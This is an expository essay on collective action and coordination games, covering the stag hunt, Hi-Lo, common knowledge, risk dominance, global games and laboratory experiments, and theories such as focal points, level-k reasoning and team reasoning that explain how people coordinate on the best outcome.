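# Common knowledge of the best outcome as an aid to coordination in collective action

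## Games in which nobody cooperating is an equilibrium

A collective action problem arises when all members of a group would gain by cooperating, yet each has a reason to hold back. Sometimes each member does better by holding back, whatever the others do. In other cases, people hold back only because they expect the others to, and they would cooperate if they expected cooperation. For these cases, game theorists and philosophers have considered a remedy that takes little effort, which is to let everyone know which outcome is best for all and that the others know it too.

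Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In the standard definition, given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, a game consists of two or more players, a set of strategies for each, and a payoff for each player from every combination of strategies. When everyone chooses once and at the same time, a strategy is just a choice. A payoff is a number that represents how good a player finds a result, and it can reflect guilt or the pleasure of winning as well as money.

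A player's best reply is the choice that gives them the highest payoff, given what the others do. A combination of choices is a Nash equilibrium when every player's choice is a best reply to the others' choices, so no one can gain by changing only their own. A Pareto improvement is a move from one outcome to another that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Such an improvement can still be possible at a Nash equilibrium, because it may require several players to change their choices at once.

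### The stag hunt

Suppose two people must each decide, without talking, whether to join a venture or take a safe option. The safe option pays 7 whatever the other person does. The venture pays 10 to each if both join, and 0 to anyone who joins alone. This is a simplified, two-player version of the game in *Let’s Dance Together* (Reddish, Fischer and Bulbulia, 2013), which offered the same payoffs in New Zealand dollars to groups of three, all of whom had to join for the venture to succeed.

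Both players joining is an equilibrium, because a player who switches to the safe option earns 7 instead of 10. Both playing safe is also an equilibrium, because a player who joins alone earns 0 instead of 7. Each player would earn 3 more if both joined than if both played safe, but neither can bring about that change by switching alone.

Game theorists call this game the stag hunt. In *The Stag Hunt*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms (2001) traces it to a passage in Rousseau about hunters who need one another to catch a deer, though any of them may run off after a passing hare. Skyrms finds the same structure in David Hume's examples of two men rowing a boat and two neighbours draining a meadow.

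What a player should do here depends on how likely the other is to join. Call that probability *p*. Joining is worth 10*p* on average and playing safe is worth 7, so joining pays only if *p* is at least 0.7. A player who has no idea what the other will do, and treats the two choices as equally likely, expects 5 from joining and plays safe. (There is also a third equilibrium, in which each player joins at random with probability exactly 0.7. It yields 7 on average, which is no better than the safe option.)

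If a lone joiner gets nothing, the threshold probability that the other player will join, above which joining is the better choice, is the safe payoff divided by the joint payoff. In Skyrms's version, a hare is worth 3 and a shared stag 4, so the threshold is 0.75. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version uses 1 and 2, so the threshold is 0.5. Both games are stag hunts because they rank the outcomes in the same order, but players need quite different amounts of confidence in each other, which Skyrms calls trust.

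In larger groups, each player needs more confidence that any given other player will join. If the venture requires all three members of a group, and each of the other two joins independently with the same probability, that probability must be about 0.84 for joining to be worthwhile. It must be 0.96 in a group of ten and above 0.999 in a group of a thousand. Hume thought two neighbours could easily agree to drain a meadow and a thousand could not, and on these assumptions the calculation supports him. Larger groups also need more confidence in each player in the minimum-effort game, where everyone's return depends on the lowest effort anyone picks.

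### Two games that resemble it

Small changes to the payoffs turn the stag hunt into a different kind of problem. The table gives one player's payoffs in three games, and the other player faces the same ones.

| Own choice and the other's choice | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma | Pure coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, and the other picks A | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A, and the other picks B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
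| B, and the other picks A | 7 | 12 | 0 |
| B, and the other picks B | 7 | 7 | 10 |

In the first two games, A means joining and B means staying out. The prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs as the stag hunt, except that someone who stays out while the other joins gets 12, perhaps by benefiting from the other's work. Staying out is then better whether the other player joins (12 against 10) or stays out (7 against 0). The only equilibrium is therefore for both to stay out, although both would prefer that both join.

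In a pure coordination game, the players only need to make the same choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) uses an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a couple lose each other in a department store and must each guess where the other will look. If A and B are two floors of the store, there are two equilibria, as in the stag hunt, but they are equally good, so the payoffs don't help the couple choose. The anthropologists Beheim and Bell (2024), in *Why cultural distance can promote*, put the choice between driving on the left and driving on the right in the same category.

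A coordination dilemma is a game in which universal cooperation and universal non-cooperation are both equilibria and everyone prefers the first. The stag hunt is the simplest example. Beheim and Bell use the term slightly more narrowly, for games in which even those who hold back gain when others cooperate, which puts the classic stag hunt on the boundary. The best outcome, called the payoff-dominant equilibrium in the technical literature, is the equilibrium that everyone prefers to every other one. Pure coordination games have no best outcome in this sense. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players prefer mutual cooperation to the equilibrium, but mutual cooperation is not itself an equilibrium, so common knowledge that it is better for both does not remove either player's incentive to defect.

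### Mistaking one game for another

An observer of a group in which nobody cooperates cannot easily tell which game the group is playing. In the table, two players who both stay out get 7 each in both the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma. The games differ in the payoff from staying out while the other player joins, which nobody can observe until someone joins.

Small details can also determine which game people are playing. In a later lecture, *Evolution and the Social Contract*, Skyrms (2007) tells three stories about two men in a rowboat after a day's fishing. In the first, there is a hot dinner across the lake, and the men sit one behind the other, each with his own pair of oars. Each would row alone if he had to, and if the other rowed he would row too, to get home sooner, so cooperation is easy. In the second, they sit side by side with one oar each. A man rowing alone only turns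 the boat in circles, so they are in a stag hunt. In the third, each has a pair of oars again, but there is no dinner and the men are very tired. Both would still rather be across the lake than camp for the night, but each prefers not to row whatever the other does, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

Repetition can also turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Suppose that in each round two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. After every round there is a 0.6 chance of another, so the expected number of rounds is 2.5. Each player can either always defect or follow the strategy Skyrms calls Trigger, which is to cooperate until the other player defects and then defect for good. Two Trigger players expect 7.5 each, and two constant defectors expect 5 each. If a constant defector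 meets a Trigger player, the defector gets 4 in the first round and 2 in each later round, for an expected total of 7, while the Trigger player expects 4. Trigger is therefore the best reply to Trigger, and constant defection is the best reply to constant defection. Each round is still a prisoner's dilemma, but the choice between these strategies for the whole relationship is a stag hunt, in which Trigger does at least as well as constant defection if the probability that the other player adopts it is at least two thirds. As Skyrms points out, this does not solve the problem of cooperation but replaces it with another, which depends on what people believe about each other.

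People can also misjudge what the other side wants. Analysts often modelled the nuclear arms race as a prisoner's dilemma in which each superpower most wanted to arm while the other disarmed. Plous (1985), in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, used survey answers from the United States Senate and from people standing in for Soviet political elites to argue that both sides preferred mutual disarmament to every other outcome, but each wrongly thought the other would rather be armed alone. If Plous was right, the two governments were in something close to a stag hunt but thought their situation was worse. Politicians have obvious reasons to say they prefer mutual disarmament, though, so survey answers are weak evidence of what they would have done.

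Fischer, Avrashi and Givon (2024), in *Subjective game structures*, studied how often people see a conflict as a prisoner's dilemma. They asked 141 participants at the University of Haifa to read about invented disputes, eight in all, between countries, tribes and factions. The participants named the options open to each side and rated the consequences by picking pictures, such as jars with more or less sand in them. The researchers converted these ratings into payoff tables. Fewer than 3 per cent of the tables resembled a prisoner's dilemma, while in 61 per cent both sides could get their best result from the same outcome. This larger group includes stag hunts, but also games in which each side does better by cooperating whatever the other does. The figures describe how readers saw fictional disputes, not how real ones work. They also depend on the method used. Fischer and colleagues note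 that earlier research on negotiation, in which people ranked the outcomes of a ready-made table, had put the share of prisoner's dilemmas at 22 to 32 per cent.

Even a long record of behaviour may not settle which game people are playing. Researchers generally treat climate policy as a free-riding problem, in which each country prefers that others bear the cost of cutting emissions. Aklin and Mildenberger (2020), in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, found the evidence for that model weak and argued that conflict over who gains and who loses from climate policy explains more. They reasoned that if free riding were the obstacle, countries would match one another's policies and do little without a formal agreement, and they found support for neither prediction. Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, replied that standard models of collective action make neither prediction, so the tests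 cannot show whether the free-riding model is right.

### What information can change

Whether information helps players depends on the type of game. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a player who is certain that the other will join still does better by staying out, which yields 12 rather than 10. Information about the other player's intentions therefore does not change the best choice unless it also changes the payoffs or the players' concern for each other. In the stag hunt, the same certainty removes the risk from joining and makes it the better choice. A player who starts out believing that the other will join with probability 0.5 needs to raise that estimate only to 0.7. In pure coordination, the two equilibria are equally good, so players need a hint about which one to aim for, and it would be false to tell them that one is better.

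In a stag hunt, information is useful if it raises each player's confidence that the other will join. Both players can know that joining together is best and still lack that confidence. Suppose each has learned the payoffs from a private letter, and neither knows whether the other received one. A player who thinks the other may never have heard of the venture has no reason to put the chance of being joined as high as 0.7.

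Philosophers describe the gap by distinguishing mutual knowledge from common knowledge. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every student in a class has heard that the instructor will be late. This is mutual knowledge, because each student knows it, though each may think she is the only one. Then a student says out loud that the instructor told him he would be late again. Nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but now each student knows that the others know, knows that the others know that she knows, and so on without end, which makes the fact common knowledge. There are also intermediate levels. If everyone knows the fact and knows that everyone knows it, but the chain goes no further, they have second-level mutual knowledge.

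Reading the stag hunt's payoffs aloud to both players in the same room would have the same effect on them as the student's remark had on the class. It would remove each player's doubt about whether the other understands the venture, but neither would learn what the other will do.

The experiment with the 7-or-10 payoffs shows that people can fail to cooperate even when the rules are common knowledge. Reddish and colleagues put 27 volunteers into groups of three and had them read lists of words aloud for six minutes, some groups in unison and others taking turns. The experimenter then read out the rules of the game, so everyone could tell that the others had heard them. The payoffs and the explanation were the same for all groups, but 62 per cent of those who had read in unison chose to join rather than take the safe 7 dollars, compared with 21 per cent of those who had taken turns.

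Not joining was a defensible choice. Even at the higher rate, the chance that two other people would both join was only about 0.38 if they chose independently, which made joining worth roughly 3.80 dollars. Answers to a questionnaire after the game also suggest that expectations about the others mattered. Volunteers who reported more trust, on a scale that included their confidence that the others would join, were much more likely to have joined. But trust did not differ measurably between the two conditions, so it remains unclear why chanting together worked, and the sample of 27 people is small.

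Nobody in that room told the group which outcome was best for all of them, although it was easy to calculate. If everyone knows which outcome is best, and knows that all the others know it, we can expect them to reach it only if that shared knowledge makes each person's belief that the others will cooperate strong enough to clear the threshold.

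## Why rational choice alone does not select the best outcome

Rational players will not necessarily clear that threshold by reasoning alone, even if they know everything relevant about the game and know this about each other. Game theorists usually examine this problem using Hi-Lo, a simpler game than the stag hunt. Two players each pick High or Low without talking. Each gets 10 if both pick High, 5 if both pick Low, and nothing if they pick differently. Neither choice guarantees a payoff, and the players' interests never diverge.

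*Explaining Strategic Coordination* (Colman, Pulford and Lawrence, 2014) describes two neighbours who enter a burning building from different sides. Two children are in one room and a third is in another. Each neighbour has time to reach only one room, and a rescue succeeds only if both go to the same one. Obviously both should go to the room with two children, but game theorists have found it surprisingly hard to derive this from their standard assumptions.

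### Why Low survives

The assumptions are these:

1. Each player is rational, which means only that they pick a best reply to what they believe the other will do.
2. The payoffs are common knowledge.
3. It is common knowledge that both players are rational.

The players here are Ann and Bob. High is Ann's best choice if she thinks the chance *p* that Bob picks High is above one third, because 10*p* is then more than 5(1 − *p*). She knows only that Bob is rational and faces the same payoffs, so he will pick High if he thinks the chance of her picking High is above one third. But his estimate depends on what he thinks she expects him to do, and she began by asking what to expect of him. Colman and colleagues call this a vicious circle.

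There is a simple reason to think that no way out of the circle exists. Suppose Ann is certain that Bob will pick Low, Bob is certain that Ann will, each is certain of the other's certainty, and so on without end. Low is then the best reply for both. Both are rational, both know it, and the payoffs are still common knowledge. Since these three assumptions can all be true while both players pick Low, they cannot imply that anyone picks High. Ann and Bob may know that they would both do better if both picked High, but neither has a reason to pick it while certain that the other will pick Low.

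The assumptions do not even guarantee that the players choose the same option. Ann could pick High because she expects Bob to, while Bob picks Low because he expects Ann to, and each could have a consistent explanation for the choice they expect from the other.

One attempted fix is for a player with no information to treat the other's two choices as equally likely. High then gives an average payoff of 5 and Low 2.5, so the player should choose High. Colman and colleagues object that if this reasoning were sound, Bob would follow it too. Ann would then know that he was certain to pick High, which contradicts the even odds she began with. Correcting her belief would favour High even more strongly, but it would not justify the even odds. The same rule also makes both players choose the safe option in the stag hunt with payoffs of 7 and 10.

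The fact that the High outcome stands out doesn't solve the problem either. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert showed, in an argument Colman and colleagues endorse, that standing out gives Ann a reason to aim for High only if she expects Bob to aim for it too.

Goodwill does not solve the problem either. Gold and Colman (2018) point out in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* that the players in Hi-Lo always get the same amount, so giving weight to the other's payoff changes nothing. In the 7-or-10 stag hunt, a player who cared equally about both payoffs would join if the chance of the other player joining were at least 0.35, rather than 0.7. But there would still be two equilibria, and the same question about which to expect.

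In experiments cited by Colman and colleagues, more than 96 per cent of players nevertheless picked High. Theories that select High all add something to the three assumptions or drop one of them. In team reasoning, for example, players ask what they should do as a pair.

### What knowing each other's beliefs would add

A player's rational choice also depends on a belief about what the other player will do. In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) call the probabilities a player assigns to the others' choices a conjecture. They proved that if two players know the payoffs, know that both are rational, and know each other's conjectures, then the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

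Suppose Ann thinks Bob might pick Low. She knows he is rational and knows his conjecture about her choice, so Low must be a best reply to that conjecture. The same reasoning applies to Bob, so each player considers possible only choices that are best replies to the other's actual conjecture.

With two players, equilibrium requires mutual knowledge but not common knowledge. This surprised many game theorists, including Aumann and Brandenburger, who had earlier written otherwise. With three or more players, the players' conjectures about one another's choices must be common knowledge, and the players need a common prior, meaning that their probabilities differ only because their information differs. One reason for the stricter requirements is that two players may disagree about what a third will do. But Aumann and Brandenburger also construct examples in which the players agree about one another,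 yet mutual knowledge of the conjectures, to any number of levels, fails to produce an equilibrium.

In Hi-Lo, these conditions rule out mismatched expectations, but they still allow both players to choose Low. Ann may know that Bob is certain she will choose Low, and Bob may know that Ann is certain he will. Aumann and Brandenburger note that for any equilibrium of any game, one can construct beliefs that meet their conditions. They do not try to explain where those beliefs come from.

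They also grant that knowing what someone else thinks is a lot to ask. Their example, which they did not want to make too much of, is a car buyer who knows what the salesman expects of her because she knows what statistics he has seen about customers' bargaining. Their result still helps show what a group would need to share. Common knowledge of the payoffs does not settle what everyone expects. Common knowledge of the expectations themselves would, but it could settle them on the worse outcome just as firmly as on the better one.

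### Adding a principle that favours the best outcome

In a 1988 book, the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten added a principle of payoff dominance to the definition of rationality, under which rational players choose a game's best outcome if it has one. This settles Hi-Lo and the stag hunt, but only by assuming that choosing the best outcome is rational, which is what needed an argument. According to Gold and Colman, Harsanyi and Selten regarded the principle as an unsatisfactory, temporary solution.

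One argument for the principle that players should choose the best equilibrium is that they would surely agree on it if they could talk, and neither would gain by breaking the agreement. Knowing this, they could choose it without talking. Robert Aumann replied with a stag hunt in which each player gets 9 if both join and 7 if both stay out. If only one joins, the joiner gets nothing and the other gets 8. A player who plans to stay out still prefers that the other join, because she would then get 8 instead of 7. She would therefore propose that both join whatever she intended to do, so the other player cannot infer her plans from the proposal. Gold and Colman report that this argument persuaded Harsanyi to abandon the principle.

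Aumann's argument is weaker in other games. In the 7-or-10 stag hunt, a player who takes the safe option gets 7 whatever the other does, so she gains nothing by misleading the other. In Hi-Lo, a player who means to pick Low wants the other to pick Low too, so she has good reason to say so.

The best outcome may also not always be the sensible one to aim for. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, imagine a bet that pays you $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet, but costs you $90,000 if the stranger declines. The best equilibrium is for both to accept. But accepting is worthwhile only if you are at least 90 per cent sure that the stranger will accept, and van Damme and Carlsson believed that many people would hesitate even after talking to the stranger.

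### Risk dominance

Harsanyi and Selten's second criterion, risk dominance, accounts for the risk of betting on the other player's choice. For each equilibrium, one calculates what each player would lose by being the only one to depart from it, then multiplies the two losses. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant.

In the 7-or-10 stag hunt, a player who deserts the joint venture loses 3, and a player who departs from the safe pair loses 7. Multiplying the two players' losses gives 9 for the joint venture and 49 for the safe pair, so playing safe is risk-dominant. When both players face the same payoffs, as here, the risk-dominant choice is the one that is better if the other player is equally likely to make either choice.

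| Game | One player's loss from leaving the best outcome | One player's loss from leaving the other equilibrium | Risk-dominant equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-Lo | 10 | 5 | Both pick High |
| 7-or-10 stag hunt | 3 | 7 | Both play safe |
| Aumann's stag hunt | 1 | 7 | Both stay out |
| The $10,000 bet | 10,000 | 90,000 | Both decline |

Harsanyi and Selten ranked payoff dominance above risk dominance, so in their original theory the stag hunt ends with both players joining. Other economists have wanted to weigh the two against each other. Silva (2024) proposes one such criterion, relative salience, in *Coordination in stag hunt games*. Critics objected to payoff dominance on the grounds that a rule for picking an equilibrium needs some basis in how individuals reason, and the same objection applies to all criteria that weigh the two.

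### Why a little doubt about the payoffs favours safety

The theory of global games supplies such a basis for risk dominance. In a global game, the payoffs are uncertain and each player observes them with a private error. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) introduced the idea. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) explains it using an example with two investors, and the same reasoning applies to the stag hunt.

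Suppose the safe option yields an unknown amount *S* instead of 7. *S* could be any number, including one above 10 or below 0. Each player has a slightly inaccurate estimate of *S* and cannot see the other's.

- A player whose estimate is above 10 plays safe, whatever the other does.
- Now take a player whose estimate is just under 10. The other's estimate is as likely to be above hers as below it, so there is about an even chance that the other sees more than 10 and plays safe. Joining is then worth about 5 at most, against nearly 10 for playing safe. She plays safe as well.
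- Once both players can work this out, the same reasoning covers someone with a slightly lower estimate, then a lower one still. It stops at 5, where an even chance of 10 is worth exactly as much as the safe option.
- The argument also runs upwards. A player whose estimate is below 0 joins in any case, so a player just above 0 has about an even chance of company and joins too. This continues until it meets the other argument at 5.

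The only plan that survives is to join if your estimate is below 5 and play safe if it is above. If *S* is really 7 and the errors are small, both players play safe, even though both are practically certain that they would get 10 each if both joined. Van Damme and Carlsson proved that in games with two players and two choices, this step-by-step elimination leaves only the risk-dominant equilibrium as the errors shrink towards zero.

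Tiny errors can matter this much because they destroy common knowledge. Suppose estimates of *S* are never off by more than 0.1, and Ann's is 7. She knows Bob's is at most 7.2, but if it is 7.2, he can't rule out that hers is 7.4. After about fifteen such steps, the chain reaches 10. So it is never common knowledge that *S* is below 10, and therefore never common knowledge that the players are in a stag hunt.

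None of this refutes the Hi-Lo argument, because a global game drops the assumption that the payoffs are common knowledge. If an experimenter reads out fixed cash payoffs to everyone in the room, it is hard to believe that players make private errors about them. The global-game argument fits better where people judge for themselves what a venture is worth, as investors do. Players don't need to go through all its steps, because Morris and Shin show that a player reaches the same answer by treating every possible share of joiners as equally likely and choosing the best reply.

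With more than two players, measures of riskiness no longer agree, as van Damme and Carlsson found in larger stag hunts. In a three-player game where all must join to get 10 each, the safe equilibrium is less risky by the product of losses if the safe option pays more than 5. The threshold is 3.82 under Harsanyi and Selten's full definition, which takes account of the number of players, and 3.33 under Morris and Shin's shortcut. All three measures therefore select the safe equilibrium when the safe option pays 7. For ten players the thresholds are 5, about 1.8 and 1, so by the last two measures a large group should be expected to choose even a very poor safe option. *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* extends the theory to any number of players and choices. Only one outcome still survives, but it may depend on the fine details of the errors.

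### The minimum-effort game

*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports the best-known laboratory test of whether groups find the best outcome by themselves. Each member of a group chose a whole number from 1 to 7, which one can think of as a level of effort. Each player's earnings, shown in dollars in the table, depended on their own number and the lowest number chosen in the group.

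| Own choice | Lowest is 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.80 | – | – | – | – | – |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | – | – | – | – |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 | – | – | – |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.10 | – | – |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.20 | – |
| 7 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.30 |

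Raising your own number by one costs you 10 cents, and raising the group's lowest number by one earns everybody 20 cents. If all the others choose the same number, your best reply is to choose it too, so there are seven equilibria, one for each number. Anyone can see from the table that the best equilibrium pays everyone $1.30 and the worst pays everyone $0.70.

Suppose you think the lowest choice among the others will be either 7 or 1. Choosing 1 gives you 0.70 in either case. Choosing 7 gives you 1.30 if the lowest choice is 7 and 0.10 if it is 1, so it is better only if 7 is more likely than 1. No number in between does better than both 1 and 7. The lowest choice is 7 only if all the others choose 7. If they choose independently, you need to be about 91 per cent sure that each will do so when there are seven others, and about 95 per cent sure when there are fifteen.

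Van Huyck and colleagues had groups of 14 to 16 play ten rounds. After each round the players learned only their earnings, from which they could work out the lowest choice. Play fell quickly to the worst of the seven equilibria and stayed there, according to *When and Why?*, Devetag and Ortmann's (2006) review of this and later experiments. The experimenters then removed the penalty for choosing a higher number than the lowest, so that nobody could lose by picking 7, and groups in four of the six sessions established the best outcome as a precedent. When the experimenters restored the penalty, the groups ended up close to the worst outcome again. Several other teams have since found the same decline with the same payoffs in groups of 6 to 14, and researchers have used the game to test whether public advice can prevent it.

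Pairs in which the same two people kept playing together did better and reached the best outcome, but pairs that the experimenters redrew at random did not. Group size cannot explain this difference, because players in both kinds of pair have only one other person to worry about. In a fixed pair, if you choose 7 and lose money by it, the person who sees the result will play with you again in the next round and may choose a higher number in response.

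Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, attributed the pattern to strategic uncertainty, meaning doubt about what other players will do. Crawford noted that traditional refinements of Nash equilibrium, which add conditions meant to rule out some equilibria, do not explain it.

Devetag and Ortmann think economists drew too pessimistic a conclusion from these groups. They conclude that failure to reach the best outcome is probably the exception, both in and outside the laboratory, because changes in the design often fix it. For example, groups coordinate better when the best equilibrium pays more or effort costs less. Both changes leave every equilibrium in place but reduce the confidence a player needs in the others, which suggests that risk causes the failure.

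Devetag and Ortmann also describe a two-player stag hunt by Russell Cooper and colleagues, with payoffs of 1,000 for joint success, 800 for playing safe and 0 for joining alone. To justify joining, a player needed to be 80 per cent sure that the other would join. Players regularly failed to reach the best outcome without communication, but the failures disappeared when both could send messages. As in the 7-or-10 game, a player who meant to play safe had nothing to gain from a false promise to join.

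### How payoffs change what people expect

If confidence is what matters, better payoffs can help by lowering the confidence a player needs, and they may also raise the confidence a player has. Anauati, Feld and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Action*, tried to separate these effects in an experiment with 320 students at two universities in Argentina.

The students played in groups of ten. Each began a round with one point, worth about 25 US cents, and could keep it or invest it in a common project. The project's chance of success equalled the share of the group that invested, so with seven investors it was 70 per cent. If the project succeeded, everyone in the group received a prize and, in three of the four versions, those who had invested received an extra amount.

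In the version without the extra amount, the only equilibrium is for nobody to invest. Investing 1 point raises the chance of winning the 1.25-point prize by 10 percentage points, which adds only 0.125 points to the investor's expected winnings. In the other versions, everyone investing and nobody investing are both equilibria.

Standard theory gives no further basis for choosing between the equilibria, so Anauati and colleagues used a method originated by Harsanyi and Selten and developed for collective action by Medina. It assigns to each equilibrium the range of initial expectations that would lead players there, rather than identifying one equilibrium as the rational one. In this game, if players expect more than a certain share of the others to invest, they invest too, and eventually everyone does. Before some of the sessions, the researchers asked the students how many people in a group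 of ten would invest, and used the answers to predict how often cooperation would prevail.

| Prize for all, and extra for investors | Share of others who must invest to make investing pay | Students' average forecast | Predicted share investing, from the forecasts | Actual share investing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 and 0 | No share is enough | 13% | 0% | 7% |
| 1.25 and 1.25 | 67% | 57% | 34% | 59% |
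| 3 and 1.25 | 51% | 61% | 60% | 81% |
| 3 and 1.75 | 33% | 79% | 91% | 93% |

Investment rose with the payoffs, as predicted, and in two versions it was well above the prediction. Investment did not collapse in these groups of ten, although effort does in groups of similar size in the minimum-effort game. The rules explain at least part of this difference. One person holding back lowered the chance of success by only a tenth, whereas in the minimum-effort game a single choice of 1 cuts the earnings of someone who chose 7 from 1.30 to 0.10.

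The forecasts rose along with the payoffs. Anauati and colleagues estimate that the higher forecasts account for about 60 to 70 per cent of the predicted increase in cooperation from the second version in the table to the fourth, and that the lower share of investors needed accounts for the rest. For the smaller step from the third version to the fourth, the forecasts account for either 38 or 71 per cent, depending on the order of the calculation.

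Within any one version of the game, students who expected others to invest more did not invest more themselves, which fits this account badly. Their forecasts may have been too rough to predict individual choices, or something besides expectations may have influenced those choices. But on average, students expected more investment in versions where cooperation paid better, and they made these forecasts before seeing anyone play. They treated the payoffs as evidence about what others would do, and the three assumptions in the Hi-Lo argument do not justify that inference.

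## How knowing the best outcome can become a reason to choose it

Several theorists have tried to justify the inference that others will choose an outcome because it pays everyone best, each by adding a premise about how people think. In all of their accounts, both players choose High in Hi-Lo. The accounts differ on the stag hunt, where a player who misjudges the other gives up a guaranteed payoff of 7.

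### What stands out to both players

Thomas Schelling proposed that people who cannot communicate with each other look for a focal point, an outcome they all expect because it stands out to all of them. Often it stands out because of a label, such as the name of a famous building. Hi-Lo has no useful labels, but High stands out because both players get more when they both choose it than when they both choose Low.

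This account has three premises: High stands out to Ann, she knows that it stands out to Bob, and people aim for what stands out. Common knowledge of the payoffs supports the first two. Gilbert objects to the third, arguing that a conspicuous option gives Ann no reason to choose it unless she expects Bob to choose it. Some game theorists avoid this problem by calling any equilibrium that players reach "focal". Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017) point out in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games* that the word then cannot explain why players reached that equilibrium.

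In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis supplied the missing step by claiming that people who have no better reason for choosing tend to pick whatever stands out. If Ann thinks Bob may have this tendency, she has an ordinary reason to expect High from him and so to pick it herself, even if he doesn't actually have it. Precedent works the same way. The outcome people reached last time stands out, and people tend to repeat what worked.

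In Hi-Lo, Ann hardly needs the tendency. She should pick High if the chance that Bob does so is above one third, and that chance would be one half even if he tossed a coin. In the 7-or-10 stag hunt, the chance that Bob joins must reach 70 per cent. If he would otherwise toss a coin, this requires a 40 per cent chance that he joins simply because the joint venture stands out. If he would otherwise play safe, it requires a 70 per cent chance. The safe option also stands out, as the only choice with a guaranteed payoff, so it isn't obvious which option the tendency favours.

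Precedent does not remove the risk either: in the minimum-effort game, groups abandoned theirs once high effort could cost them money again.

Lewis's account fits ordinary people better than it fits the ideal players of game theory. If it is common knowledge that Ann and Bob never do anything without a reason, neither can expect the other to pick High just because it is conspicuous. The account also fits some of the evidence poorly. Faillo and colleagues cite evidence that a single unpleasant label often works well as a focal point, but someone who was merely picking would presumably prefer a smiling face to a sad one. People seem to look for something that will work for both of them, which need not be what either would pick on a whim.

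### Best replies to simpler players

Level-k theory turns Lewis's idea into a model with exact predictions. Level-0 players do not think about the other player, and modellers usually assume they choose at random. Level-1 players choose the best reply to level 0, level-2 players choose the best reply to level 1, and so on. In the closely related cognitive hierarchy theory, players reply to a mixture of all the levels below their own. According to Colman and colleagues, experiments suggest that level 1 is the most common, followed by level 2, and that higher levels are very rare.

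If level-0 players choose at random, a level-1 player treats the other's two choices as equally likely, so she picks High in Hi-Lo and plays safe in the stag hunt. A level-2 player makes the same choices in reply, as do players at every higher level. The model therefore selects the risk-dominant equilibrium in both games.

The even-odds argument for High failed because Ann could not consistently suppose both that Bob reasoned as she did and that he chose at random. Level-k theory avoids this contradiction by having Ann think Bob is less sophisticated than she is. But Bob thinks the same of her, because everyone at level 1 or above believes they reason at least one step further than the others. Colman and colleagues think people are unlikely to hold such a patronising belief.

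The prediction for the stag hunt also depends heavily on what level-0 players do. If they chose the action with the largest possible payoff, they would join, and so would everyone above them. This dependence is awkward because modellers often assume that no actual players are at level 0 and that such players exist only in other players' beliefs.

### Choosing as if the other will follow

Ann uses the Stackelberg heuristic if she acts as though Bob will foresee her choice and make his best reply to it. Colman and Bacharach (1997) proposed this heuristic in *Payoff Dominance and the Stackelberg Heuristic* as a psychological explanation of why people choose the best outcome. They named it after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who modelled situations in which one side moves first and the other follows.

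Ann works out Bob's best reply to each of her options. In Hi-Lo, his best reply to High is High, which gives her 10, and his best reply to Low is Low, which gives her 5, so she picks High. In the stag hunt, his best reply to joining is to join, which gives her 10, and his best reply to playing safe is to play safe, which gives her 7, so she joins. Bob reasons the same way, and the heuristic yields a solution if their choices form a Nash equilibrium. Colman and Bacharach proved that it yields one in every game of common interests, where one outcome is better for everyone than any other.

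Ann never considers what happens if she joins alone, so the heuristic leaves out risk. She would join even if the safe option paid 9.99, although a player who weighed the chances would then need to be 99.9 per cent sure that Bob would join too.

The obvious objection is that Bob cannot see Ann's choice, so his own choice won't change if she switches from High to Low. Colman and colleagues reply that players need only act as if the other could anticipate them, and that game theory places almost no limits on what players may believe. This reply allows Ann to hold the belief but gives her no reason to hold it. The two players' beliefs are also hard to reconcile, because each acts as the leader and treats the other as the follower, although both use the same heuristic.

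Joachim Krueger and others have suggested a simpler belief, that other people will choose as one does oneself. They call the theory social projection. In one version, Ann starts out thinking that every possible share of people choosing High is equally likely, and she treats her own choice as a sample of one. Choosing High then raises her probability that Bob chooses High to two thirds, and choosing Low does the same for Low. High is therefore worth 6.67 to her and Low 3.33. In the 7-or-10 stag hunt, a probability of two thirds is slightly too low for her to join, because joining is worth 6.67 and the safe option is worth 7. She would join only if she had a stronger expectation that Bob would match her choice.

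Colman and colleagues object that Ann gets her evidence only after she has chosen, so the expectation she bases on it cannot be what led her to choose. She could imagine making each choice in turn, but an imagined choice is poor evidence of what Bob will do. People also have experience of how others behave, and observing their own choice should add little to it.

### Asking what we should do

In standard game theory, Ann asks what she should do, given what Bob is likely to do. The economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach proposed that she could instead ask what the two of them should do. In this approach, called team reasoning, she finds the combination of choices that is best for the pair and does her part in it.

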